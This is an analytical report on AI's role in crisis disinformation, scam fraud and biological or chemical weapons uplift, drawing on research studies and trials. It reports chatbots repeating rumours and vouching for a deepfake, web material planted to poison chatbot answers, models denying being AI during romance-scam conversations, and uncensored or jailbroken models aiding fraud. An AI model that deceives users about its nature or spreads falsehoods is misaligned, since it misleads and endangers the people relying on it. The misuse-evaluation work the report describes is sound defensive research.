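People are more easily exposed to disinformation in the hours after an attack, when they are searching for news and the police have said little. *Adding Fuel to the Fire*, which the Alan Turing Institute published in February 2026, examines those hours. It draws on a review of existing research, interviews with 25 experts and a simulated security incident, according to Horton (2026), in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*. It identifies at least 15 major crises between July 2024 and December 2025 in which AI helped to spread harmful or misleading material.

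The first was the murder of three girls in the English town of Southport. Anti-migrant riots followed false rumours about the suspect's identity. The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI's role in fake news* reported that Channel3Now, the website that first published a false name for the suspect, came from a service that promised customers AI-written content and a passive income. The motive seems to have been advertising revenue. *Riot Starter* (Stockwell, 2026), by one of the institute's researchers, adds that AI-generated songs urged people to "hunt down" groups associated with the attacker.

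After the attack at Bondi Beach in December 2025, a pro-Kremlin network shared a deepfake, an AI-made image that showed a real survivor apparently faking his injuries. It got more than 10 million views, and Grok, the chatbot built into X, told users it was authentic. During the fighting between Israel and Iran in 2025, both sides circulated AI-made videos of missile strikes, which could have misled civilians looking for safety. After a car drove into crowds at Liverpool's victory parade that year, 40% of the speculation that the driver was a migrant came from inauthentic accounts, apparently again seeking advertising money.

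Chatbots can malfunction and add to the confusion without anyone intending it. When asked about a breaking story, they search the web, find the rumours and repeat them as fact. During the conflict between India and Pakistan in 2025, Grok misidentified old footage from a Sudanese airport as an Indian missile strike. A disinformation operator could exploit this weakness by planting material for chatbots to find.

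Fifteen crises are enough to show that AI content now regularly accompanies major emergencies, but not how much of the harm it caused. In Southport, recommendation algorithms and posts by influential politicians also spread the rumours, and a parliamentary inquiry blamed the lack of official information. People have rioted over false rumours for centuries, but AI probably changed how quickly a profit-seeking website with hardly any staff could turn a rumour into something that looked like journalism.

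### Elections

Political campaigns can buy the exposure that covert operators struggle to get. Their ads can mislead people with a deepfake of an opponent, though an AI-made picture that replaces stock footage hardly misleads anyone. Sam Stockwell, who wrote the *Riot Starter* article, says in Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises* that many deepfakes have shown politicians in situations that never happened, to convince voters that those politicians are untrustworthy.

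CETaS, the Turing Institute centre where Stockwell works, also lists financial scams and attempts to lower turnout among the misuses of AI in elections during 2025. It says some political parties made the problem worse. Its research on the 2024 elections in Britain, France and the European Union found that AI content had made it harder to tell truth from fiction and had incited harassment of candidates, according to Poland Insight.

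Stockwell says there is no evidence so far that AI has directly influenced an election result, and Poland Insight quotes his estimate that only 4% to 5% of the disinformation in the European elections came from AI tools.

### Is the danger overstated?

Sceptics can make a good case from these results that AI has little effect on disinformation. Only about 1% of the social media content that users or platforms flag as misleading is classified as AI-generated. Studies reviewed in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that relatively few people consumed much fake news and that consumption was heavily concentrated in particular groups. Those people may well have sought it out because they already agreed with it. If disinformation was never limited by the supply of falsehoods, making them easier to produce should change little.

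The 1% figure could be too low by an unknown amount, because investigators can count only what they recognise, and good AI text looks like any other text. Low consumption of fake news also doesn't prove that people would resist it if they saw more of it. CREST distinguishes acute effects, such as a riot, from chronic ones that build up slowly through repeated targeting. Chronic effects are especially hard to detect, since a campaign that made people slightly more distrustful each year might never produce a measurable event.

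The more serious objection to the sceptics' view is that distribution, which they consider the bottleneck, may be getting easier. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics. An operator who can influence what those chatbots say can reach people without building a following. State-aligned groups have tried this by flooding the web with slanted material in the hope that models will be trained on it or cite it. According to The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026), chatbots occasionally link to websites that belong to foreign operations. How much this has changed anyone's views is unknown.

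The sceptics currently have the stronger argument about ordinary posts from fake accounts. Their case is much weaker for emergencies, where a rumour needs to survive only a few hours, and for long private conversations with a persuasive AI. Their best evidence concerns broadcasting and has little bearing on either.

### Detection, labels and crisis response

Software for detecting AI content is unreliable. Deepfake detectors perform about 50% worse on real-world fakes than on researchers' standard test sets. Operators also try to hide their use of AI. Several in OpenAI's reports removed the long dashes that readers associate with ChatGPT, which left a garbled sentence in one article on a Ghanaian news site. A developer could log everything its model writes and check suspicious text against the log, but this raises privacy problems and wouldn't cover a model that the operator runs privately.

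According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, labeling content as AI-generated has not proved effective at reducing manipulation, and people who know a lot about AI are as easily deceived as anyone else. Labels may still give voters information they have a right to.

Another approach is to focus more on how accounts behave than on what they post. A CREST (2026) seminar favoured this partly because it avoids arguments about free speech. Dozens of accounts that post the same text in the same rhythm are easy to recognise as coordinated, and Stockwell says AI tools have become quite effective at finding them. But a real swarm would vary its timing and wording to avoid detection.

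Developers can refuse requests and ban users, and a ban sometimes exposes a larger operation. OpenAI found the fake Burke Institute by investigating a few AI-written social media posts. But when ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign against Takaichi, the operators evidently went ahead without it. The operators' reports mention DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models they could run on their own computers.

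The Turing Institute's researchers want the British government to decide in advance how serious an AI-driven rumour must be before officials intervene, and to arrange for AI companies to share data during an emergency. It isn't currently clear who would be in charge. CREST counts at least six departments and agencies that deal with foreign influence, and Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that responsibility for elections, online safety and crisis communication is also divided among different bodies.

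AI can help responders too. After the Southport riots, a monitoring tool called SMART traced how fast the false claims had spread and where in the country they were concentrated. In a trial with about 2,000 participants, a chatbot called DebunkBot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about a fifth, and the effect was still there two months later. But DebunkBot had well-established facts to argue from, and these may not exist yet in the first hours after an attack. The Turing researchers therefore want chatbots to warn users prominently that their answers about an unfolding incident can't be relied on.

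## How does AI change fraud?

A fraudster can soon tell whether a scam worked by whether the money arrives, but someone who runs a covert influence campaign may never learn whether it changed anyone's mind. Fraud can also succeed at a much lower rate. A scam can be very profitable if it catches one target in a thousand, a rate at which a political message would mostly have failed.

Banks separate two kinds of payment fraud. In unauthorised fraud, a criminal uses someone's card or account without permission. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the criminal tricks the account holder into sending the money. AI matters most for APP fraud because it depends on persuasion. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) explains that banks find this fraud hard to detect because the victim makes the payment, so the password, device and timing all look normal.

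### From the first message to the money

Researchers know most about romance-baiting, in which a scammer befriends or courts someone online and steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Most were low-level workers, mainly survivors of human trafficking, and 30 were more senior, such as managers and money launderers. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found targets and talked to them. The other 13% extracted and laundered money or handled technology and strategy.

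The work starts with mass messaging. Operators buy identities for $70 to $100, use them to open social media or dating profiles, and send strangers casual openers, such as a "wrong number" text. They ask those who reply about their job, family and investment experience, and drop anyone who seems poor or unreceptive. AI makes these messages cheap to write. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) put the cost of writing a scam email tailored to one person's social media posts at 0.2 to 0.4 US cents. But operators still need accounts to send messages from, and platforms close those.

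The scammer then adopts a false identity. One trafficked worker posed as a successful woman in her thirties in the beauty industry, a field chosen because most men wouldn't ask much about it. AI can write the backstory, translate the messages and alter a face for the occasional video call. Some of the other tools were already cheap. Another trafficked worker said that a copy of a trading website, including its source code, sells online for a little over $200.

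The conversation then lasts for weeks or months, and AI saves the most labour at this stage. Workers already copied and pasted from scripts, and Gressel and colleagues found that scam organisations were widely using language models. To test whether a model could replace the workers entirely, the researchers had 22 volunteers exchange messages for a week with a human operator and an AI agent, believing both were human. The volunteers trusted the agent more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human. With so few volunteers, a handful of people could have changed these percentages considerably. The experiment also tested only whether the agent could build trust, and didn't test whether it could take people's savings.

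Once a victim trusts the scammer, a manager takes over. The victim sees invented profits and can often withdraw a little real money, and the manager then presses them to invest more. If the victim tries to withdraw a larger sum, the scammers demand made-up fees. Nothing obvious prevents AI from doing this work too, but syndicates have kept it for senior staff because it is the most valuable part of the job.

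Finally, scammers need somewhere to send the money. They commonly route bank transfers through money mules, people whose accounts they use to pass stolen funds along. Some mules do this unknowingly, after answering a fake job advert or falling for a romance scam themselves. AI can help to recruit mules, but it can't replace their accounts. BioCatch, a company that sells fraud detection, says in its foreword to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) that criminals have also used deepfakes to get past identity checks when opening accounts. Banks can freeze these accounts, so a larger scam operation needs a steady supply of new ones.

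### Instructions or labour?

AI might also teach people how to commit fraud. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) tested this at the AI Security Institute in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*. They wrote sequences of twelve prompts for romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives, following each crime from planning to expansion. Some prompts stated a criminal purpose, while others gave an innocent reason, such as preparing a security presentation. They gave the prompts to fourteen models and had another model grade the answers from 1, a refusal, to 6, a tool that could carry out the task almost unaided.

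On practical usefulness, 88.5% of answers scored 1 or 2, meaning a refusal or generic information. Only 5.6% scored 4 or higher, where 4 meant ready-to-use material. Answers to the innocent-sounding prompts scored 0.86 points higher on average than answers to the openly criminal ones. But the largest differences were between models. Two "uncensored" open-weight models, with their safety training deliberately undone, scored 4 or higher in 22.5% of their answers. One of these, a small version of Llama 3.1, was the most helpful model tested. Newer and larger models were not generally more helpful.

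The models date from 2025 or earlier. The researchers used only basic jailbreaks and relied on experts' judgement of what a web search would find instead of testing it. The UK AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* stresses that the study did not cover images, audio or video, which many newer scams use.

The result is consistent with the interviews. A scam company already has playbooks and trainers, so it hardly needs a chatbot to explain romance fraud. It needs someone to answer thousands of messages, and a request for a warm reply to a lonely stranger doesn't look criminal. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three popular safety filters, which flagged none of them. Models from all the major vendors they tested also denied being AI when a user asked directly. AI therefore seems to help fraudsters much more by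 writing their messages than by teaching them how to commit fraud.

### Cloned voices and faces

Voice-cloning software learns a person's voice from a recording and then speaks new words in that voice. Less than 30 seconds of audio can be enough, according to *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026), which lists several large thefts. In 2019, criminals imitated a German chief executive's voice and stole $243,000 from a British energy subsidiary. A year later, a clone of a director's voice helped thieves take $35 million from a bank in the United Arab Emirates.

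Scammers also use video deepfakes to imitate other people's faces. They can prepare a video in advance or alter their own face during a call, though live alteration is harder because the image has to keep up with their movements. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with people who appeared to be senior colleagues. Some job applicants also disguise their voices in online interviews, and a cough that doesn't match the picture can expose them. These applicants usually want access to the employer's network more than the salary.

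AI can also talk to the victim. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) cites researchers who built voice agents that carried out common telephone scams from start to finish. A scammer no longer needs to be a good actor or speak the victim's language.

Impersonators stole large sums from companies before they had AI tools to help them. *Small models, big threats* (2026) describes the case of Ubiquiti, a technology company that lost more than $46 million in 2015 to emails aimed at its employees. A voice on the phone can make a false instruction more convincing, but the thief still needs an employee who can make large payments and a company that lets one person approve them.

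### What a target is worth

A scam is profitable when the chance of success multiplied by the average loss per victim exceeds the cost per target. Suppose a scam succeeds with 0.1% of its targets and takes £2,000 from each victim. Each target is then worth an average of £2 (0.001 × £2,000), so the scammer would lose money by spending £5 per target on human labour but make a profit by spending 10p on automated labour.

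| | Human labour | Automated labour |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per target | £5 | 10p |
| Profit or loss per target | £3 loss | £1.90 profit |
| Success rate needed to break even | 1 in 400 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Smallest average loss that covers the cost, at a 0.1% success rate | £5,000 | £100 |

With 100,000 targets, the human-run scam costs £500,000 and brings in £200,000. The automated scam brings in the same amount from the same number of victims for £10,000. Its operators therefore have reason to keep contacting more people until the success rate drops to one in 20,000. Most of those people will lose only time, but they will receive far more scam messages.

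The cheaper scam also reaches poorer people. Scammers who pay £5 per target at this success rate have to look for people who can lose at least £5,000, which is one reason the compounds ask about jobs and investments so early. At 10p per target, they can break even on a student with £100. The change is much smaller for scams against companies, which were already worth a person's time. Impersonating a chief executive brought in an average of just over £28,000 per confirmed case in Britain in 2025, so £5 of labour would break even at a success rate of one in 5,600.

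The numbers are invented but plausible. The average British APP case cost about £2,300 in 2025. *Game of Phones* (2026), a study of software that keeps phone scammers talking, estimated the cost of an automated conversation at $0.10 to $0.30. A romance scam that lasts for months would cost more. *I Do Intend to Deliver* notes that an automated scam works only if the AI is very cheap, if most conversations are with people who will pay, or if each payment is large enough to cover the cost of conversations with people who don't.

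The sum leaves out much of what happens after a target agrees to pay. Suppose banks stop half of the payments and launderers keep half of the rest. The £2 then falls to 50p. Suppose also that one target in a hundred reaches a manager, whose time costs £40 per case. That adds 40p per target, raising the total cost to 50p, so the automated scam only breaks even. Automating the conversation helps scammers most when the later steps also cost little.

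The success rate won't stay the same either, because people who get ten similar messages a week become warier and rival scammers compete for the same victims. Labour in the compounds may also cost much less than £5 per target, since syndicates use force and debt to hold down pay. *I Do Intend to Deliver* cites UN investigators' estimate that hundreds of thousands of trafficked people have been forced to run online scams. Software would still appeal to the syndicates because it doesn't need dormitories that the police can raid.

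### Reported losses

Americans reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025, 26% more than in 2024, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Investment scams accounted for $8.6 billion. Business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment, accounted for another $3 billion. People aged 60 and over lost $7.7 billion, 59% more than in 2024.

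Many victims never report the fraud. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* quotes an estimate from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, that fraud may have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024. That is more than ten times the losses reported to IC3 that year, although the two figures don't cover exactly the same crimes.

British banks recorded £1.28 billion in fraud losses in 2025, up 4%, across 4.06 million cases. All of the increase came from authorised push payment (APP) fraud, which rose by 19% to £576.4 million, while unauthorised fraud fell by 5%. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, counts one case per defrauded card or account, so the number of victims is lower than the number of cases.

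Losses fell in the scams where a cloned voice should help most. Losses to criminals posing as police or bank staff fell by 18% to £55.5 million, the lowest on record, and losses to those posing as chief executives more than halved to £5.6 million. Invoice scams also reached a record low. Telephone banking fraud, where a cloned voice might fool a bank's voice recognition, fell by 53% to £7.9 million. UK Finance says voice recognition still works well, though fewer customers now bank by phone.

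Scams in which the victim willingly pays the scammer grew quickly instead. Losses rose by 40% for investment scams, 23% for romance scams and 65% for advance-fee scams, in which the victim pays a charge or deposit for something that never arrives. All three reached record highs, as did scams involving goods that don't exist. AI-written conversation and AI-generated adverts could well have contributed. But criminals had another reason to switch to these scams, because banks are better at stopping a payment to the wrong account than a payment to someone the victim trusts. Many victims take months or years to realise what has happened, so some of the 2025 losses began with conversations held when AI was much weaker.

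There is some evidence of the growth in volume that the calculation predicts. BioCatch recorded 62% more scam attempts at nine British financial institutions in 2025, while the number of APP cases across the industry rose by only 7%. The figures come from different sources, but we would expect this pattern if attempts had become cheaper and less likely to succeed. Average losses fit the prediction less well. The average loss per card fraud has fallen from £410 in 2015 to £158, a trend that started long before chatbots, while the average loss per APP case rose by about 11% in 2025.

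### How much is due to AI?

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. These complaints made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, and business email compromise for $30 million. Losses to "distress" scams, in which a caller may imitate a relative in trouble, came to just over $5 million.

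These figures are probably too low because few victims can tell whether a person or a machine wrote to them. The FBI suggests this by comparing the $632 million with the $8.6 billion lost to all investment scams. A complaint may also mention AI because the victim bought into a fake "AI trading" scheme, whether or not the scammer used AI to sell it. IC3 did not use the AI label in its 2023 or 2024 figures, so no trend can be reported yet.

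*Small models, big threats* reports that about a quarter of American adults surveyed had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had. The share who experienced one themselves could be much smaller, because one victim with ten friends could produce eleven positive answers. The answers also don't show whether anyone paid.

Even a perfect count of scams that used AI would not measure how much AI increases fraud. If a chatbot writes a message that a worker would otherwise have pasted from a script, AI was involved in the theft but may not have increased the loss. Measuring the increase would require knowing how many of the victims would have escaped if the scammer had not used AI, and neither banks nor police collect that information.

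According to a statement in UK Finance's press release, criminals' use of AI helped drive the surge in authorised fraud, but its annual report does not count AI cases. The claim is plausible, but banks have a reason to stress how advanced the criminals are, since they want technology companies to share the cost. The firmest official figure is therefore the FBI's 4%, though AI could have played some part in a far larger share of losses. Nobody knows how much of the loss would disappear without AI.

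### Defences

A simple precaution against a cloned voice is to hang up and ring back on a number obtained earlier. This works however good the clone is, because the scammer would also have to control the real person's phone. It doesn't help against a romance scam, where the number belongs to the scammer from the start. Companies can also require a second employee to approve any change of bank details. UK Finance attributes the fall in police and bank impersonation scams to advertising campaigns and warnings during payments, though no trial has separated their effect from that of other changes.

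Banks can check whether the name a customer types matches the name on the receiving account. This catches many redirected payments but does little to stop a victim who intends to pay the person named.

Delays help most when a scam depends on urgency. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 extra hours while they investigate. A parent fooled by a fake call from their crying child will probably discover the truth in that time. But victims of romance scams, who make almost ten payments on average, may wait and then confirm the payment.

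The evidence for intervening in person is better. Under the Banking Protocol, branch staff who suspect a scam call the police. In 2025 they made 12,034 emergency calls and prevented £58.8 million in losses, nearly £5,000 per call. But victims made only about 1% of APP payments in a branch that year and 79% through a mobile app, so the scheme can't reach most victims.

Since October 2024, Britain has also required banks to reimburse most people, charities and very small businesses for APP fraud losses of up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks normally split the cost, which gives the receiving bank a financial reason to look for money mules. Banks returned 88% of the losses covered by the rules in the first year, about £173 million according to Computer Weekly. In the United States, the three largest banks behind the payment service Zelle reimbursed victims of comparable scams only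 12% of the time in 2023.

Reimbursement helps victims, but the criminals still keep the money. The British rules also don't cover international payments or transfers between two accounts at the same bank, and the consumer group Which? has pointed to sharp increases in fraud through both. APP losses through international payments rose by 40% to £69.6 million in 2025. Across all APP fraud, including cases outside the rules, victims got back about 61% of their money, but only 48% in investment scams.

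Britain's offence of failing to prevent fraud, in force since September 2025, is less relevant to AI-enabled scams than its name suggests. It makes a large organisation liable if an employee or agent commits fraud to benefit the organisation or its clients, unless the organisation had reasonable procedures to prevent it. A company whose sales staff used AI to invent customer testimonials might be guilty. The offence does not cover a scam compound in Myanmar, or make a social network liable just because a stranger advertised a fake investment there.

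Those adverts are an important gap, since two-thirds of APP cases begin online. In one test, UK Finance shared intelligence with a major platform, which then detected 30% more fraudulent adverts. Banks want the law to require more of this and want platforms to contribute to the cost.

AI developers who monitor accounts could spot one customer carrying on hundreds of similar romantic conversations. Monitoring accounts is more promising than filtering single messages, but it doesn't cover open-weight models. The AI Security Institute has set up a programme on criminal misuse that includes tests of audio, images and video, which its text study left out. It is also studying AI agents, which *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes as a possible way to sustain large-scale crime without human supervision.

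Defenders can also use AI to waste scammers' time. In the simulated calls of *Game of Phones*, the best model kept a scammer talking for 42 turns, though the scammer still won 41% of the time. An hour on such a call keeps a worker in a scam compound away from real victims, but an automated scammer would lose perhaps 30 cents and could carry on thousands of other conversations at the same time.

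## How far can AI help someone towards a biological or chemical weapon?

A fraudster can profit from one success in thousands of attempts, but someone who wants a biological or chemical weapon must complete a series of difficult steps, and failing at one can end the attempt. AI has become very good at the steps that mostly involve reading and reasoning. In one 2026 study, beginners answered hard biology questions far more accurately with AI than with a search engine. But in the largest public trial in a laboratory, beginners with AI were no more likely to finish the work. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and developers have released much more capable ones since.

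### From intent to delivery

Policy analysts often split the path to a biological or chemical weapon into five stages. The first is intent, the decision to cause mass casualties, which very few people ever make. The second is knowledge, which means choosing an approach and understanding what it involves. The third is acquisition of materials, equipment and somewhere to work. The fourth is production in a laboratory or workshop, and the fifth is delivery of the weapon to the intended victims. The police may intervene at any stage.

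AI advice helps most with knowledge. A chatbot can pull together scattered publications, explain them at the reader's level and answer follow-up questions, which a textbook can't do. It may also help with production by suggesting why something went wrong. It helps less with acquisition, because a supplier that requires a licence will still ask for one.

Production also depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and written instructions can't fully convey. For example, a beginner can read that dough should be kneaded until it feels right, but doesn't know what that feels like. Laboratory work requires many similar judgements, which scientists usually learn by working alongside someone experienced.

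Because an attacker has to complete every stage, help with an easy stage changes little. Suppose someone has a 50% chance of succeeding at each of the knowledge, acquisition and delivery stages, but only a 1% chance at production. Their overall chance is about one in 800. If AI guaranteed success at the knowledge stage, that would rise to one in 400. If AI instead raised the chance at production from 1% to 10%, it would rise to one in 80. The numbers are invented and real stages aren't independent, but this difference is why researchers care so much about whether AI helps people in the laboratory as well as on paper.

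### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo tried both kinds of weapon in the early 1990s. It had thousands of members, a lot of money, its own buildings and trained scientists. It ran a biological programme for several years and repeatedly attempted attacks in and around Tokyo, none of which is known to have killed anyone. Its chemical attacks injured thousands and killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and 14 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, counting two victims who died many years later. Even the chemical programme fell far short of the leaders' plans. The expensive plant they built for large-scale production never worked as intended.

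Sceptics about AI often cite this case. If a rich group with scientists and several years to spend could not make a biological weapon work, a chatbot seems unlikely to make the difference for someone working alone. But the same history can support the opposite conclusion. Aum had few experienced specialists and made basic mistakes, and an AI model that answers technical questions as well as an expert might have caught some of them. Better advice would still not have made Aum less secretive, improved its management or stopped its leaders from punishing dissent.

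### How the two threats differ

A chemical weapon harms the people exposed to it, so an attacker who wants more victims generally needs more material. Some biological agents spread from person to person, and a small release could in theory start an epidemic. This is why most concern about catastrophe focuses on biology. Chemical attacks tend to stay local, but they have happened more often, including in Syria's civil war. Their victims usually fall ill quickly, whereas doctors may take days to notice an outbreak and longer to establish that someone caused it.

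The treaties differ too. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can inspect factories, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors.

There is much less public evidence on how much AI helps people with chemistry than with biology, and results from biology may not carry over to chemistry. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run studies of how much AI helps people. Biology was the main subject of six of the 16 studies they discussed, more than any other subject.

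### Tests on paper

In the first well-known experiment, RAND (2024), an American research institute, randomly assigned teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model. Experts then judged whether the plans were viable, and RAND found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. RAND acknowledged that the models had given some "unfortunate outputs", but these generally matched what anyone could find online.

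That result is now mainly of historical interest. It came from only 15 teams, too few to detect anything but a large effect, and the models dated from the summer of 2023. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) used examples of model output to argue that AI could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. But examples can't show how much further that user would get than someone with a search engine.

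Zhang, Knight and colleagues made that comparison for work done on a computer in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy, and alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long task, either with AI or without it. The tasks came from eight benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest ones.

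AI raised the beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure seems to be an odds ratio, and accuracy with AI was closer to three and a half times as high as without it. On a test of practical virology problems, beginners scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts with internet access scored 22.2%. Beginners with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

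The models often did better still when they worked alone. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2%, while beginners who could consult AI scored 25.3%. The beginners had apparently ignored good answers or asked the wrong questions. They were also too sure of themselves, which could waste weeks in a laboratory. When people in the AI group said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time.

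AI didn't help on one benchmark, where the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper at the start. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this explains the result. If so, much of AI's value on such tasks may come from finding the right source, and it would help someone who already has that source less.

Planning an attack takes more than answering questions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that Amazon ran on one of its own unreleased models. The researchers asked 527 non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks. The chemical and biological participants had taken at least one relevant university-level course but had no degree in the subject. They had to imagine themselves as a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100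 casualties.

In each field, one group planned with the internet alone, another planned with AI from the start, and a third planned without AI and then used it to revise the plan. Scientists and security specialists graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI. To count as "material" uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant, equal at least 10% of the scoring scale, and appear both in plans made with AI from the start and in plans revised with it. Only the radiological plans met that standard.

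| | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| Plans made with AI | 90 | 94 |
| AI instruction rated expert-level | 69% | 19% |
| Graders' estimate that the weapon would reach its target | 11% | 7% |
| Graders' estimate of mass casualties | 11% | 2.6% |
| Material uplift over the internet alone | No | No |

Graders often rated the AI's chemistry instruction as highly as an expert's, but people without AI used public sources to produce plans of similar scientific quality to those made with AI. AI improved the practical side of the revised chemical plans, such as organisation and secrecy, by an amount close to the threshold. The standard was deliberately strict, so a model could give real help with one kind of planning and still not meet it. The percentages in the table are guesses about plans that nobody carried out.

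### Beginners in a laboratory

The few earlier hands-on studies were either short or small pilots with ten participants or fewer. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly chose 77 people who could use both AI and the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

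Participants worked on five tasks that together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks ranged from handling small volumes of liquid accurately to producing a harmless virus. Staff taught them only safety, leaving them to work out the methods themselves and choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant items. The assessors who checked the participants' samples didn't know who had used AI.

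Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). AI seemed to help most with keeping cells alive, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, although it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also finished that task about six days earlier. Across the later tasks, a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

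Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. With so few successes, it would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it, but it probably didn't produce the fivefold or tenfold improvement that somebody might have expected from benchmark scores.

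The result surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had tried to predict it. They had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to finish the core tasks, so they overestimated what beginners could do even without AI, as well as how much AI would help. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models and had a researcher on the trial, said the result had led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat.

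Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show how a skilled person does the work. On one task the models often gave wrong answers, which beginners would have had trouble noticing. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

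A real attempt would be harder in some ways, because the researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory, simplified some tasks and didn't ask participants to obtain materials or join the steps into one continuous project. It would be easier in other ways, because participants could not study the tasks at home and had to stop after eight weeks.

### What the trials can't settle

A trial covers one route to one goal. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned that finding no uplift on one pathway doesn't rule out uplift on the others. Researchers also can't recruit terrorists, so they use students or paid volunteers, who have less reason to persist after a failure and more reason to follow safety rules.

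Other problems are particular to AI. A developer can update a model halfway through a trial, sometimes without telling anyone, whereas a drug stays the same throughout. People in the comparison group can also cheat easily, because chatbots are widely available. In the laboratory trial, four people in the internet group said they had occasionally used AI tools for study, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. Participants also know whether they are using AI, so their expectations may affect how hard they try.

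Several interviewees thought that results depended heavily on users' skill with AI, which is improving. Someone who gets little from a chatbot today might get much more after six months of practice. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training and acknowledge that this may have been too little. But people who used AI more did no better at keeping cells alive, which suggests that they needed to learn how to use it well.

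The largest problem is that the models tested are old. According to METR, four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running. Participants in that trial mostly used Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3 and related models, and GPT-5 arrived only in about the last two weeks. Most participants in Zhang's study used similar or slightly older models. Developers have since released many others, including Claude Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

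Newer tests suggest that progress has continued, at least in work done on a computer. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents can increasingly do computer-based biology that once required an experienced biologist. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, August 2026) found that many benchmark tasks had become uninformative and that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks thought most relevant to real risks. According to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found a similar improvement on biology questions, but the models it tested still struggled to complete a DNA design task from start to finish.

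The choice of comparison also affects what a result means. In a small trial described in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection tested whether an early version of its new model, Beam, gave beginners more help with a biological plan than Kimi K3 did. This is a sensible way to estimate how much risk one more release adds, but if every developer compares its model only with the latest rival, each increase can look small while the total keeps growing. An interviewee quoted by Paskov and colleagues called this the "boiling frog" problem. A fixed comparison with the internet alone would show the total, although it is becoming artificial now that search engines include AI.

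### Are experts the greater worry?

All the trials so far have involved people with little training. Critics say this tests the people least likely to succeed. A working scientist already has tacit knowledge and access to equipment, and can recognise a bad answer. The scientist can immediately act on AI advice that speeds up a difficult project or fills a gap in a neighbouring subject. In the paper-based tests, beginners using the models often did worse than the models alone, but an expert would presumably make better use of them.

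Sceptics reply that there are few experts, and that far fewer want to commit mass murder. Employers can vet experts, and colleagues may notice odd behaviour. Experts also need AI least, because they could already do much of the work. In 2001, letters containing a biological agent killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a government biodefence laboratory had sent them, though some outside scientists doubted parts of the evidence. If the FBI was right, the case supports both sides, since the attacker was an expert but didn't use AI.

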